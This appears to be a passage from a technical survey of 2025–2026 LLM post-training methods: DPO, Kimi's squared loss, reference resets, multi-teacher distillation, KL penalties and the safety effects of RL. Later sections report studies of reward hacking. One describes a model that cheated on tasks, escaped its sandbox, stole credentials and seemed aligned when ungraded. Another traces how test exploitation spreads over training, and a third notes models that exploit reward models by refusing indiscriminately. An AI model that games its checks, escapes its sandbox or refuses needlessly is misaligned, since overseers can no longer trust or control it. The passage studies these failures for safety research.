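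Sampling temperature is another choice that developers don't seem to have settled by careful testing. According to Timbers, the Kimi and GLM-5 teams both change it during training but recommend opposite directions. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* argues for starting high, to encourage varied responses, and then lowering it.

People with small budgets still use DPO. Verma's book, written from experience with one or a few GPUs, includes a web agent trained by imitation, then DPO, then GSPO. Lambert expects DPO to keep working for people building a recipe from scratch who need gains at low cost. Moonshot had tried DPO in Kimi k1.5, as one of several ways to turn long reasoning into shorter answers.

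All of this evidence comes from organisations that publish their methods. Lambert finds Chinese developers much more willing than others to share detailed technical information. One of the hardest things to learn about a closed lab is how it divides its compute between pretraining and later training, because the split reveals where the lab expects progress. Published reports are also selective, and Lambert warns that recipes may be more alike than their descriptions suggest. DPO has clearly lost its place in the main open-weight recipes, but it is unknown whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google still use it somewhere.

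### Kimi's squared loss

*Kimi k1.5* (2025) came out in the same month as DeepSeek-R1 and went back to the closed-form policy. At each iteration, Moonshot takes the current model, π_i, as the reference policy and maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_i. (The Kimi reports write β as τ.) The best policy, π*, then satisfies the equation behind DPO, with π_i as the reference:

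r(x, y) − β · log Z(x) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_i(y|x) )

DPO subtracts one response's version of this equation from another's to cancel log Z. Moonshot keeps single responses. It puts the policy under training in place of π* and minimises the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over responses sampled from π_i:

E[ ( r(x, y) − β · log Z(x) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_i(y|x) ) )² ]

Because the equation holds for every response, the samples don't have to come from the latest policy. Moonshot can make several updates from one batch, then use the result as the next reference policy and start again.

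This still requires log Z. With k responses to a prompt, a developer can estimate Z by averaging e^(r/β) over them. Moonshot found that it could replace β · log Z with the average reward, r̄. *Kimi k1.5* justifies this on the grounds that the two become equal as β grows. The approximation is poor when β is small. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the average reward is 0.70, while β · log Z is 0.73 at β = 10, 1.03 at β = 1 and 1.84 at β = 0.1.

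The gradient is easier to recognise than the loss. Up to a constant factor, each response moves the parameters in the direction

( r − r̄ ) · ∇log π(y|x) − (β/2) · ∇( log( π(y|x) / π_i(y|x) ) )²

The left-hand part is the REINFORCE update with a group average as its baseline, like GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. The right-hand part is the k2 estimator of the KL penalty, which Moonshot got by starting from the closed form. Tang and Munos later showed that k2 has the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy, while GRPO's k3 does not.

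Moonshot also left out the value network, partly for efficiency and partly because of how it would score mistakes. If a model makes a mistake partway through a solution and then recovers, an accurate value network would still penalise the mistaken step, because that step lowered the chance of success. Moonshot argues that a model learning to reason should try such steps, because it learns to correct itself by recovering from them.

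The method worked at scale. Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME 2024, about the same as R1-Zero, after training with a context of 128,000 tokens. Moonshot then used the same squared loss, with the average reward, on Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. K2's tasks were more varied, so the team set a token limit for each type of task and added a penalty for exceeding it. They also added a term that trains the model on hand-picked examples, much as InstructGPT's objective had included pretraining text.

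### What the average reward changes

*Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out which policy this loss leads to. The closed-form policy meets the target for every response at once if the loss uses the true log Z, but the targets conflict when the average reward replaces it.

Suppose 10% of a model's responses to a prompt are correct, a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.05. The loss then sets a target of making each correct response e^18 (about 66 million) times as likely and each wrong one e^−2 (about 0.14) times as likely. No policy can meet this target, because probabilities must add up to 1. The best compromise makes correct responses nine times as likely and leaves wrong ones with 10% of the total probability.

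The formula that Xu and colleagues derived gives these pass rates after one ideal update at β = 0.05:

| Pass rate before | After, with the true log Z | After, with the average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99.999% | 52% |
| 10% | over 99.999% | 90% |
| 50% | over 99.999% | 99.998% |

The approximation makes training more cautious, mostly on prompts the model usually fails. Xu and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to maximising a different objective exactly:

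E[ r ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_i) − (λ/2β) · χ²(π ‖ π_i)

The extra penalty, χ² (chi-squared), is the average of (π/π_i − 1)² over the old policy's responses, so it grows quickly when a response becomes many times more likely. Its coefficient is λ/2β, where λ follows from the rewards. For pass-or-fail rewards with pass rate p, this coefficient approaches p(1 − p)/2 as β shrinks, so the χ² penalty remains while the KL penalty fades away.

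Caution is useful because a developer sees only a few responses per prompt, so one lucky answer can change the targets sharply. If none of 16 responses is correct, the targets leave the policy unchanged. If one is correct, the estimated log Z rises from 0 to 17.2, and the target probability of each wrong response becomes 30 million times lower. Using the average reward instead of log Z makes it only 3.5 times lower.

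Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on mathematics, making 16 rounds of updates from each batch. The table gives average scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, in percent:

| Method | 7B model | 30B mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient with fresh samples for every update | 18.5 | not run |
| Kimi's loss with the average reward | 19.6 | 44.0 |

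Kimi's loss matched or beat the fresh-sample method on the smaller model while processing tokens about 4.5 times as fast. The more faithful version, which estimated log Z, was very unstable and could collapse even with a much larger β. These are the best results from two or three values of β, and the two competitions have only 60 problems in total, so the small leads are weak evidence. The contrast with the log Z version is stronger evidence that the approximation works better than the quantity it replaced, at least when samples are scarce.

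### Why Kimi resets the reference policy

Moonshot also departs from RLHF by changing the reference policy during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) shows why this may matter more than the squared loss.

A base model with good coverage, meaning that it already produces one of the best responses fairly often, can still be hard to improve. One paper constructs a case in which ordinary REINFORCE drives the probability of the best response almost to zero while the average reward keeps rising. Learning then stalls for an exponentially long time, even with perfect gradients. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to stop the early collapse.

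A REINFORCE step can make the best response less likely. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and probabilities of 5%, 60% and 35%, and the policy has one adjustable score per response. REINFORCE adjusts each score in proportion to the response's current probability, so B's score rises much more than A's. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the average reward from 0.59 to 0.66 but lowers A's probability to 4.8%. The closed-form policy with β = 1 multiplies each probability by e^r before normalising, which raises A's probability to 6.9%.

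Huang and colleagues propose keeping the penalty strong and periodically resetting the reference to the latest policy. Each stage solves an easy problem near the current reference, and many stages together can move the policy far from where it started. They prove that, with these resets, the number of samples and updates Kimi's loss needs depends on the base model's coverage. The proof covers versions of the loss with the average reward and with log Z. It also covers simplified forms of PPO and GRPO with resets, so the guarantee is not specific to the squared loss.

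The proofs assume that the policy writes single responses and that training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features. The failure case is also artificial, although Huang and colleagues expect similar collapses in practice. DeepSeek had already reset R1's reference policy every 400 steps without relying on this theory.

### The loss in later Kimi models

For *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot moved from whole responses to tokens. Apart from a scaling factor, each token contributes

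clip(ρ_t) · ( r − r̄ ) − β · (log ρ_t)²

where ρ_t is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. If log ρ_t leaves a fixed range, the token contributes no gradient from the reward. PPO's clipping depends on whether the advantage is positive or negative, but this rule does not. Moonshot introduced it to limit the effect of the probability mismatch between generation and training software, and found it essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

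K2.5 keeps the squared penalty but applies it to each token's log-ratio, whereas the older loss squared the log-ratio of the whole response. Suppose each token in a 10,000-token response becomes slightly more likely, with log ρ_t = 0.001. The log-ratio for the whole response is 10, which the older loss squares to get 100. K2.5's squared log-ratios add up to only 0.01. The new penalty therefore barely restrains slow drift in one direction, and minimising the loss no longer fits the closed-form policy. Moonshot kept the moving reference, the average-reward baseline and the form of the penalty, but dropped the regression that had justified them.

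Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. According to the research notes *Kimi K3* on Hugging Face, Moonshot trained nine specialist models for different domains and levels of reasoning effort, then merged them by on-policy distillation.

"Distillation" can mean training a model on the outputs of another company's more capable models, or, in on-policy distillation with several teachers, combining models that a company trained itself. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3 may have learned from more capable models' outputs, an accusation that Chinese developers often face. It reports that K3 came close to leading Western models on popular benchmarks but lagged well behind in mathematics and cybersecurity.

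### Combining specialists

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) has three steps, as Interconnects describes it. A developer trains a specialist model for each domain, usually by imitation and then reinforcement learning. A general student model then writes its own responses to prompts from all the domains. Finally, the specialist for each prompt's domain computes its own probability for each token in the student's response, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the specialist's.

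MiMo-V2-Flash introduced the method with about six teachers, and DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than ten. Lambert gives several reasons for its spread. A single reinforcement learning run that mixes mathematics, code and agent tasks eventually improves some abilities at the expense of others. Training separate specialist models avoids this conflict, and different teams can train them in parallel. The method also needs only modest changes to existing reinforcement learning software.

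Distillation can help where reinforcement learning gets no signal. If every attempt at a task fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero, but a teacher still provides feedback on every token. Verma turned to on-policy distillation after a 14-billion-parameter model trained stably with reinforcement learning but didn't learn to fix bugs in full software repositories. Verma also cites Alibaba's Qwen team, which reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning needed. The compute saving is smaller for a developer who first has to train the teacher.

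### DPO's identity in the other direction

On-policy distillation looks unrelated to RLHF, since it has no reward. But minimising reverse KL to a teacher is a case of the RLHF objective. Let π_T be the teacher. The reverse KL is the average of log(π/π_T) over the student's own responses. Adding and subtracting log π_ref gives

−KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[ log( π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The right-hand side is expected reward minus a KL penalty, with β = 1 and a reward of log(π_T/π_ref), the teacher's implicit reward, which is central to DPO. DPO fits a policy's implicit reward to preferences, while on-policy distillation takes the implicit reward of a finished policy and uses it to train another policy by reinforcement learning.

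The partition function here equals 1, because the terms it sums, π_ref · (π_T/π_ref), are the teacher's probabilities. The closed-form policy is therefore the teacher itself.

Suppose the teacher is the closed-form policy from the running example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The student then receives those rewards shifted by a constant, without access to the reward model. With β = 0.5 instead of 1, the student's probabilities for A, B and C would move past the teacher's 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, which is the optimal policy for the original rewards at β = 0.5.

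The choice of π_ref makes no difference to plain distillation, because it cancels. *Motif 3* (2026) accordingly describes combining seven specialists with no reference policy and no task rewards. The choice does affect how to interpret the log-ratio. If the teacher was trained from π_ref with KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the log-ratio reflects what the teacher learned in that training, including how to exploit any flaws in the reward. If the teacher came from somewhere else, the log-ratio also reflects accidental differences in style and data.

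### Learning from one sampled token

The identity concerns whole responses, but developers apply it one token at a time. *Motif 3* uses only the teacher's log-probability for the token the student sampled, although its software could compare full distributions. For a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's and a response of 10,000 tokens, full distributions take about a gigabyte at two bytes per number, while the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens take 20 kilobytes.

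Rewarding each sampled token by log(π_T/π) gives the right gradient, on average, for the KL divergence at that position. For the KL divergence of the whole response, the gradient has the same bias as GRPO's per-token KL penalty, because it ignores how a token affects the text that follows. If the teacher and student give the same probability to an opening step, that step gets zero reward, and so no penalty, even when it leads the student into an argument that the teacher would never make.

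If the student can match the teacher exactly at every position, this bias does not change the best policy. It matters when the student is too small to match the teacher, as it often is. *OvisOCR3*, for example, distilled teachers with 4 billion parameters into a student with 0.8 billion for reading text in documents.

Sampling a single token is also noisy. Suppose the student picks between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the teacher prefers 0.5 and 0.5. The student gets a signal of −0.59 when it samples the more likely token and +1.61 when it samples the other, which happens one time in ten. Comparing both probabilities would give the whole signal every time. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) found that matching the teacher on several of the student's most likely tokens gave better overall results than using the sampled token, especially on document parsing and general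 text recognition. Both versions ignore later tokens, so noise or lost detail probably explains the difference.

Comparing only the student's most likely tokens introduces another error, because it leaves out tokens that are likely under the teacher but very unlikely under the student. Sampling from the student would rarely produce those tokens either, so this is a general weakness of learning from the student's own outputs.

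*UI-MOPD* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces on several platforms, uses k3 to estimate the divergence based on sampled tokens. That estimator worked poorly in Tang and Munos's distillation experiment. It may do less harm here because the agent also learns from task rewards, and the method removes the teacher's penalty once the agent performs well enough.

### Mismatched teachers and uneven domains

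The identity holds for any teacher, but Nvidia found that teachers from substantially different training pipelines do not combine well through straightforward distillation, according to the Nemotron 3 Ultra report as quoted by Interconnects. Nvidia ran into this because it was developing the teachers and the student in parallel. It hypothesizes that different imitation data produced different styles of reasoning, so the student's responses were unlike those the teacher had been trained on, and the teacher's probabilities for them were unreliable.

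Like DPO, distillation has a coverage problem, because its signal is unreliable on text that the teacher would not have generated. Sampling from the student keeps the training data relevant to the student but doesn't bring it any closer to what the teacher would generate.

Some developers reduce the mismatch by bringing the student and teacher closer together at the start. The *OvisOCR3* student began as a merged model, as did the student in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), which averages the specialists' weights before distillation. Timbers recalls a paper that recommended that the student learn from a series of the teacher's intermediate checkpoints, so that the teacher is never too far ahead.

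Some domains can also influence training more than others. *Open-MOPD* (2026) tries to correct imbalances between abilities, using teachers for mathematics, code and instruction following and a target share of one third for each. Response length may be one source of imbalance, since the limit is about 16,000 tokens for mathematics and code but 2,000 for instruction following. If every token counts equally, one long mathematics response can outweigh eight instruction-following ones. This is a new version of the length problem in GRPO's loss.

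*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* argues for a simpler method. The method needed 50 updates to reach a score that the strongest version of *Open-MOPD* reached in 120. But its batches were twice as large, so it used only about 17% fewer prompts (25,600 against 30,720).

Even with compatible teachers, distillation usually doesn't close the whole gap between the starting student and the teacher. The Nemotron 3 Ultra report measures the share of that gap that closes. For example, a student that starts at 60 and finishes at 76, with a teacher at 80, has recovered 80%. Timbers noticed that a significant but not huge gap remained on most benchmarks. It is also unclear how much better on-policy distillation is than having the student imitate the specialists' written solutions, as Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1.

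## What alignment techniques in use in 2026 still take from these derivations

The KL penalty to a reference policy relies more heavily on a derivation than any other alignment technique in use in 2026, since the closed-form policy shows where penalised training should end up. Character training often uses DPO's loss, but the preference pairs mainly determine what the model learns. When developers merge a safety specialist into a general model by distillation, the mathematics implies only that the student will come to resemble the teacher, so the student's safety depends on how they trained the teacher.

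### The KL penalty with a learned reward

The penalty assumes that a reward model's scores are reliable near the reference policy and less reliable further away. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far a policy can usefully move if the reward model learned from M comparisons. They used a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that the gain in true reward can't exceed

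σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL divergence from the reference, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the reference can't raise this limit, and the policy may begin to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Collecting ten times as many comparisons moves that point by only about 2.3 nats. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The results closely matched the predicted dependence on M.

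Long responses use up a KL budget faster because small shifts in token probabilities add up. Some of these shifts may only reflect harmless rewording, so the total KL is also harder to interpret.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) removed the reference policy by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random. Repeating DPO's derivation with this bonus gives the core of SimPO's loss, but not its length normalisation or target margin. They then tested the bonus in online training on Reddit summarisation, using Pythia models and a learned reward model.

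At a learning rate of 10^−6, which suits KL-penalised training, the models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all over-optimised. At 10^−7, the smallest and largest trained stably, but the smallest did about as well without the bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point, even at half that rate.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference policy, while the entropy bonus slightly rewards that drift. Suppose the policy writes a garbled 50-token summary with a log-probability of −50, and the reference policy would give it −90. With a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 0.05 × 40 = 2 from the reward. The entropy bonus, which Çağatan and Akgün divided by length, adds 0.05.

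Very tight PPO clipping didn't stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from failing either. These are single runs on one task, so the odd result for the middle size may be due to chance. The runs still suggest that a low learning rate is an unreliable substitute for the penalty when the reward is learned.

### Why reasoning runs often drop the penalty

Verifiable rewards stay reliable however far the policy moves from the reference model, so the KL penalty is less necessary, and removing it saves the computation needed to run that model. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found that removing the penalty made little difference to the mathematics accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training with GRPO and no penalty raised the model's average score on five tests from 41% to 54%.

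A fixed reference can also hold back learning. Suppose 5% of a model's responses to a prompt are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 1, the closed-form policy is correct only 12.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues cite ProRL, a long-training project in which the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow learning.

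Dropping the penalty entirely reduces the variety of valid strategies a policy uses, which accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose two valid strategies start with probabilities of 30% and 20%, and everything else fails. As β shrinks towards zero, their probabilities under the closed-form policy approach 60% and 40%. With no penalty at all, according to the theory of Cheng and colleagues, the policy ends up using only the strategy that was more likely at the start.

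A weak KL penalty may not prevent collapse either. *ARMOR* found reverse KL insufficient for stable improvement in long runs, because a policy can collapse onto a few shortcuts with little penalty if the reference already uses them. Switching entirely to a shortcut that the reference uses 1% of the time adds at most 4.6 nats of KL divergence. At DeepSeek-R1's β of 0.001, the resulting penalty is less than 0.005, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

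Periodically resetting the reference to the latest policy is a compromise. In the 5% example, ten stages at β = 1, with a reset after each stage, raise the pass rate to 99.9%. Huang and colleagues show that if every stage reaches its optimum, the remaining gap in reward after T stages is at most β · log(C)/T, where C is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce one best response. If C is 20, the gap after 30 stages at β = 1 is at most about 0.1.

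The strong penalty at each stage also helps prevent the collapse that can stall REINFORCE, in which the best responses become too rare to learn from. In Huang and colleagues' analysis, clipping can't replace this penalty because it limits the noise from extreme probability ratios but doesn't determine the policy that training moves toward.

Developers also reset the reference model for practical reasons. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refreshes it so that a model rewarded for brevity doesn't suddenly stop reasoning. However, the small changes between resets add up, so the penalty gradually stops keeping the model close to the original, which was its main value for alignment.

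### Character training with preference pairs

Character training shapes an assistant's general manner and apparent values, such as how candid or flattering it is. Anthropic's version builds on a constitution, a written list of principles, and OpenAI trains its models to follow a document called the Model Spec. Neither company has disclosed its full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues released the first open implementation in *Open Character Training* (2025), which covers 11 personas and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

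Each persona had about ten first-person statements. A larger model answered prompts with these statements in its instructions, and the model in training answered without them. DPO treated the larger model's answers as the chosen ones. The trained model then wrote 12,000 self-descriptions and conversations with itself, and learned to imitate them.

To measure character, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and had another model identify the choice. The three models' rankings of about 150 traits had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 afterwards, so the models had converged on similar characters.

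DPO's derivation doesn't explain this success very well. As in Olmo 3's delta learning, the source of each response decides which one wins. The exact optimum is therefore

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( p_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )^(1/β)

where p_T is the larger model's distribution. At β = 1, this is simply the larger model. Maiya and colleagues used β = 0.1, which raises the ratio to the tenth power. If the larger model jokes in 40% of its answers and the untrained one in 20%, the optimum jokes in more than 99.9%. Yet the trained models were coherent and didn't exaggerate their traits. Maiya and colleagues had added a KL penalty and a likelihood term, and they trained only small adapters, so training probably stopped well short of DPO's optimum. The contrast in the data seems to matter more than the exact form of the loss.

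Character training needs what the model learns to carry over to new situations and survive later training. Maiya and colleagues found that their models kept to a persona under adversarial prompts better than models steered by instructions or by changes to their internal activations. This is useful evidence about new prompts, but it is little evidence about whether the persona would survive thousands of updates on coding tasks.

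A likely replacement keeps the constitution and drops the preference pairs. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), a teacher model given a constitution scores every token of the responses the student generates. Plain self-distillation of this kind fails differently in safety training than in reasoning, so the method fine-tunes the teacher first. Across 12 benchmarks, it balanced safety and helpfulness better than GRPO or ordinary on-policy distillation.

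### Whether later reinforcement learning erodes safety training

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) used the closed-form policy to argue that RLVR should not change a model's safety. In their model, a response follows one of several paths, and training gives more weight to the paths that succeed more often. If safe paths succeed as often as unsafe ones, this reweighting doesn't change how often the model responds safely.

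They also derived a weak worst-case limit for when that condition fails. With a very small β and a prompt the model solves half the time, the limit allows the safety rate to change by 100 percentage points. The theorem also treats each prompt separately. No response to a harmful request earns a reward, so the ideal policy wouldn't change on those requests. But a real network shares parameters between prompts, so training on mathematics could change how it responds to harmful requests, and the theorem doesn't cover that effect.

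The experiments are therefore more informative. The table shows how often models gave harmful responses on the largest of five benchmarks, which has 1,000 prompts:

| Starting model | Further training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
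| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR with GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR with REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |

Cho and colleagues found that, averaged across all models and benchmarks, RLVR reduced harmful responses by 3 percentage points, while imitation raised them by 25. But the improvement in this table comes entirely from a mathematics model that gave harmful responses most of the time before RLVR. Models that had already learned to follow instructions, and so had more safety to lose, got slightly worse. Only the 32-billion-parameter model's harmful response rate rose by clearly more than the sampling error, and it barely changed on the other four benchmarks. RLVR seems to reduce safety far less than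 imitation in these results, but the runs were fairly short and used school-level mathematics and code.

A much larger experiment at Anthropic gave a worse result. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used large-scale reinforcement learning to train an Opus-class model on 80 production environments that they knew allowed reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task as intended.

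The resulting model cheated on its training tasks, and in simulated security tests it also broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never carried out an unauthorised attack. The trained model still appeared aligned where there was no clear grader, and ordinary behavioural tests would probably have missed the change.

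This fits Cho and colleagues' condition, because in a hackable environment an unsafe path succeeds more often than an honest one, so safety and success are no longer independent. Qi and colleagues did not compare optimisers or KL penalties, so their experiment doesn't show whether a stronger penalty would have helped.

### Optimisers compared on safety

Direct comparisons of optimisers on alignment outcomes are scattered and hard to combine:

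- *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) trained models for safety with a learned reward. Online methods did poorly, GRPO especially, which is consistent with models exploiting the reward model by refusing indiscriminately.
- *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) compared DPO, PPO, RLOO and GRPO on reasoning models. PPO and GRPO made the final answers safe but not the reasoning that preceded them.
- *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) found that three variants of GRPO gave no improvement over the original in average safety error.
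- *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made reasoning models safer than imitation did. Imitation also lowered one model's score on a hard science test from 49.2% to 47.5%, while reinforcement learning left it at 49.7%.

Cho and colleagues concluded from a 0-to-4 harmfulness score that GRPO and REINFORCE++ affect safety almost identically. Yet the rates of harmful responses in the table differ by almost 15 percentage points. Different teams trained the two models, so this difference may not be due to the algorithm.

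Smaller choices can matter as much. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) changed DPO to emphasise the opening tokens of a response, where a model usually either refuses or starts to comply. The change raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's safety rate from 45.2% to 82.1%.

This evidence is limited compared with that on mathematics and code, where a single study used 400,000 GPU-hours. Most of these comparisons count harmful responses and refusals. Comparisons that measure honesty or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are much harder to find. A developer choosing between GRPO and CISPO can consult fitted learning curves for mathematics but will find little evidence on honesty.

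### Safety specialists merged by distillation

Some recent training recipes treat safety as one speciality among several. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist models into a 250-billion-parameter model, including specialists for human preference, safety and abstention. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection's Beam combines an alignment specialist with one for agent tasks. In Solar Open 2, the KL divergence from the teacher is the whole objective, so the teacher serves as the reference model.

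Merging assumes that the teacher's feedback stays reliable on the student's own text. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) notes that this may stop being true as the two models diverge. This could be a particular problem for safety, because a teacher that nearly always refuses has seldom produced a half-finished harmful answer. Its token probabilities partway through one may therefore be a poor guide for recovering.

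Rare failures also produce little signal. *Motif 3* uses batches of 512 responses, one per prompt. If one prompt in twelve were about safety and the student failed on 1% of those, a batch would contain a failure less than half the time.

How developers assign prompts to teachers may matter most. Solar Open 2 sends each prompt to exactly one specialist, so the coding specialist scores responses to coding prompts and the safety specialist never does. If reinforcement learning has taught the coding specialist to exploit tests, the student will learn to do the same. Merging therefore assumes either that every specialist behaves well in its own domain or that safety learned on other prompts will carry over.

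The direct evidence on safety transfer is encouraging but small in scale. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher that had learned safety during pretraining and a student of the same size. Training on the student's own responses transferred more of the teacher's resistance to attacks than training on the teacher's responses, which could even leave the student more vulnerable to attacks than ordinary safety training did.

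On-policy distillation also has alternatives. Microsoft had MAI-Thinking-1 imitate its specialists' outputs, and *No Pain, More Gain* lists merging the specialists' parameters as another option. Either method would keep the safety specialist and its data.

### Arguing from past replacements

Developers moved from PPO to DPO and then to GRPO and corrected versions of it within a few years. This history doesn't prove that today's alignment techniques will fail in the same way as models grow.

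The cases are few and closely related, though. GRPO inherited PPO's clipping, while DPO, Kimi's loss and on-policy distillation all use the same closed form. They are also famous, and methods often become famous by replacing another method or being replaced. The Bradley–Terry loss for reward models and baseline subtraction have lasted much longer and attract less attention. Most DPO variants never became common enough for anyone to report their replacement.

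Developers dropped these methods because alternatives scored higher, cost less or trained more stably. None of the main replacements was a response to a simplified loss producing a misaligned model. DeepSeek did avoid learned reward models for reasoning because policies exploited them, but the problem was in the reward rather than in a simplification of how it was optimised. Developers often kept the mathematics of the algorithms they abandoned. Cho and colleagues' safety theorem and Huang and colleagues' resets both start from the closed-form policy that DPO used.

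This history is a good reason to expect the algorithms to change again, but it can't reliably predict how the resulting models will behave. It does raise the concern that developers may have missed harmful effects of removing the KL penalty, because they judged the removal mostly by its effect on mathematics and code.

### The case that longer training weakens any anchor

A more serious objection, which doesn't depend on history, is that reinforcement learning repeatedly favours whatever earns more reward. Even a slight reward advantage for bad behaviour can therefore eventually overcome a strong initial tendency to behave well.

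Suppose a model exploits its tests in 0.5% of attempts and otherwise works honestly. Exploits always pass, and honest attempts pass 80% of the time. With β = 1 and a reset after every stage, the closed-form policy gives:

| Stages | Attempts that exploit the tests | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 3.6% | 0.81 |
| 30 | 67% | 0.93 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.00 |

A developer who stopped after ten stages would see almost nothing wrong. With a fixed reference at β = 1, the share would stay at 0.6%, but honest work on hard problems would also improve very little. Lowering β allows more improvement but also more exploitation. Preference training only sets the starting share, so halving that share to 0.25% would delay the same outcome by three or four stages.

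The calculation also shows how supervision could reverse the trend. If a judge catches 30% of exploits and gives them no reward, they earn 0.7 on average, which is less than honest work earns, so each stage makes exploits rarer. Reflection took this approach with Beam. It graded code in a separate environment, gave zero reward to submissions that a judge classified as hacks, and removed tasks when new hacks appeared.

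But no judge catches every kind of exploit equally well, so training will still favour the ones it misses. Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models improve. They recommend attacking the environments before training to find flaws, monitoring transcripts during training, and limiting the damage from any hacking that gets through.
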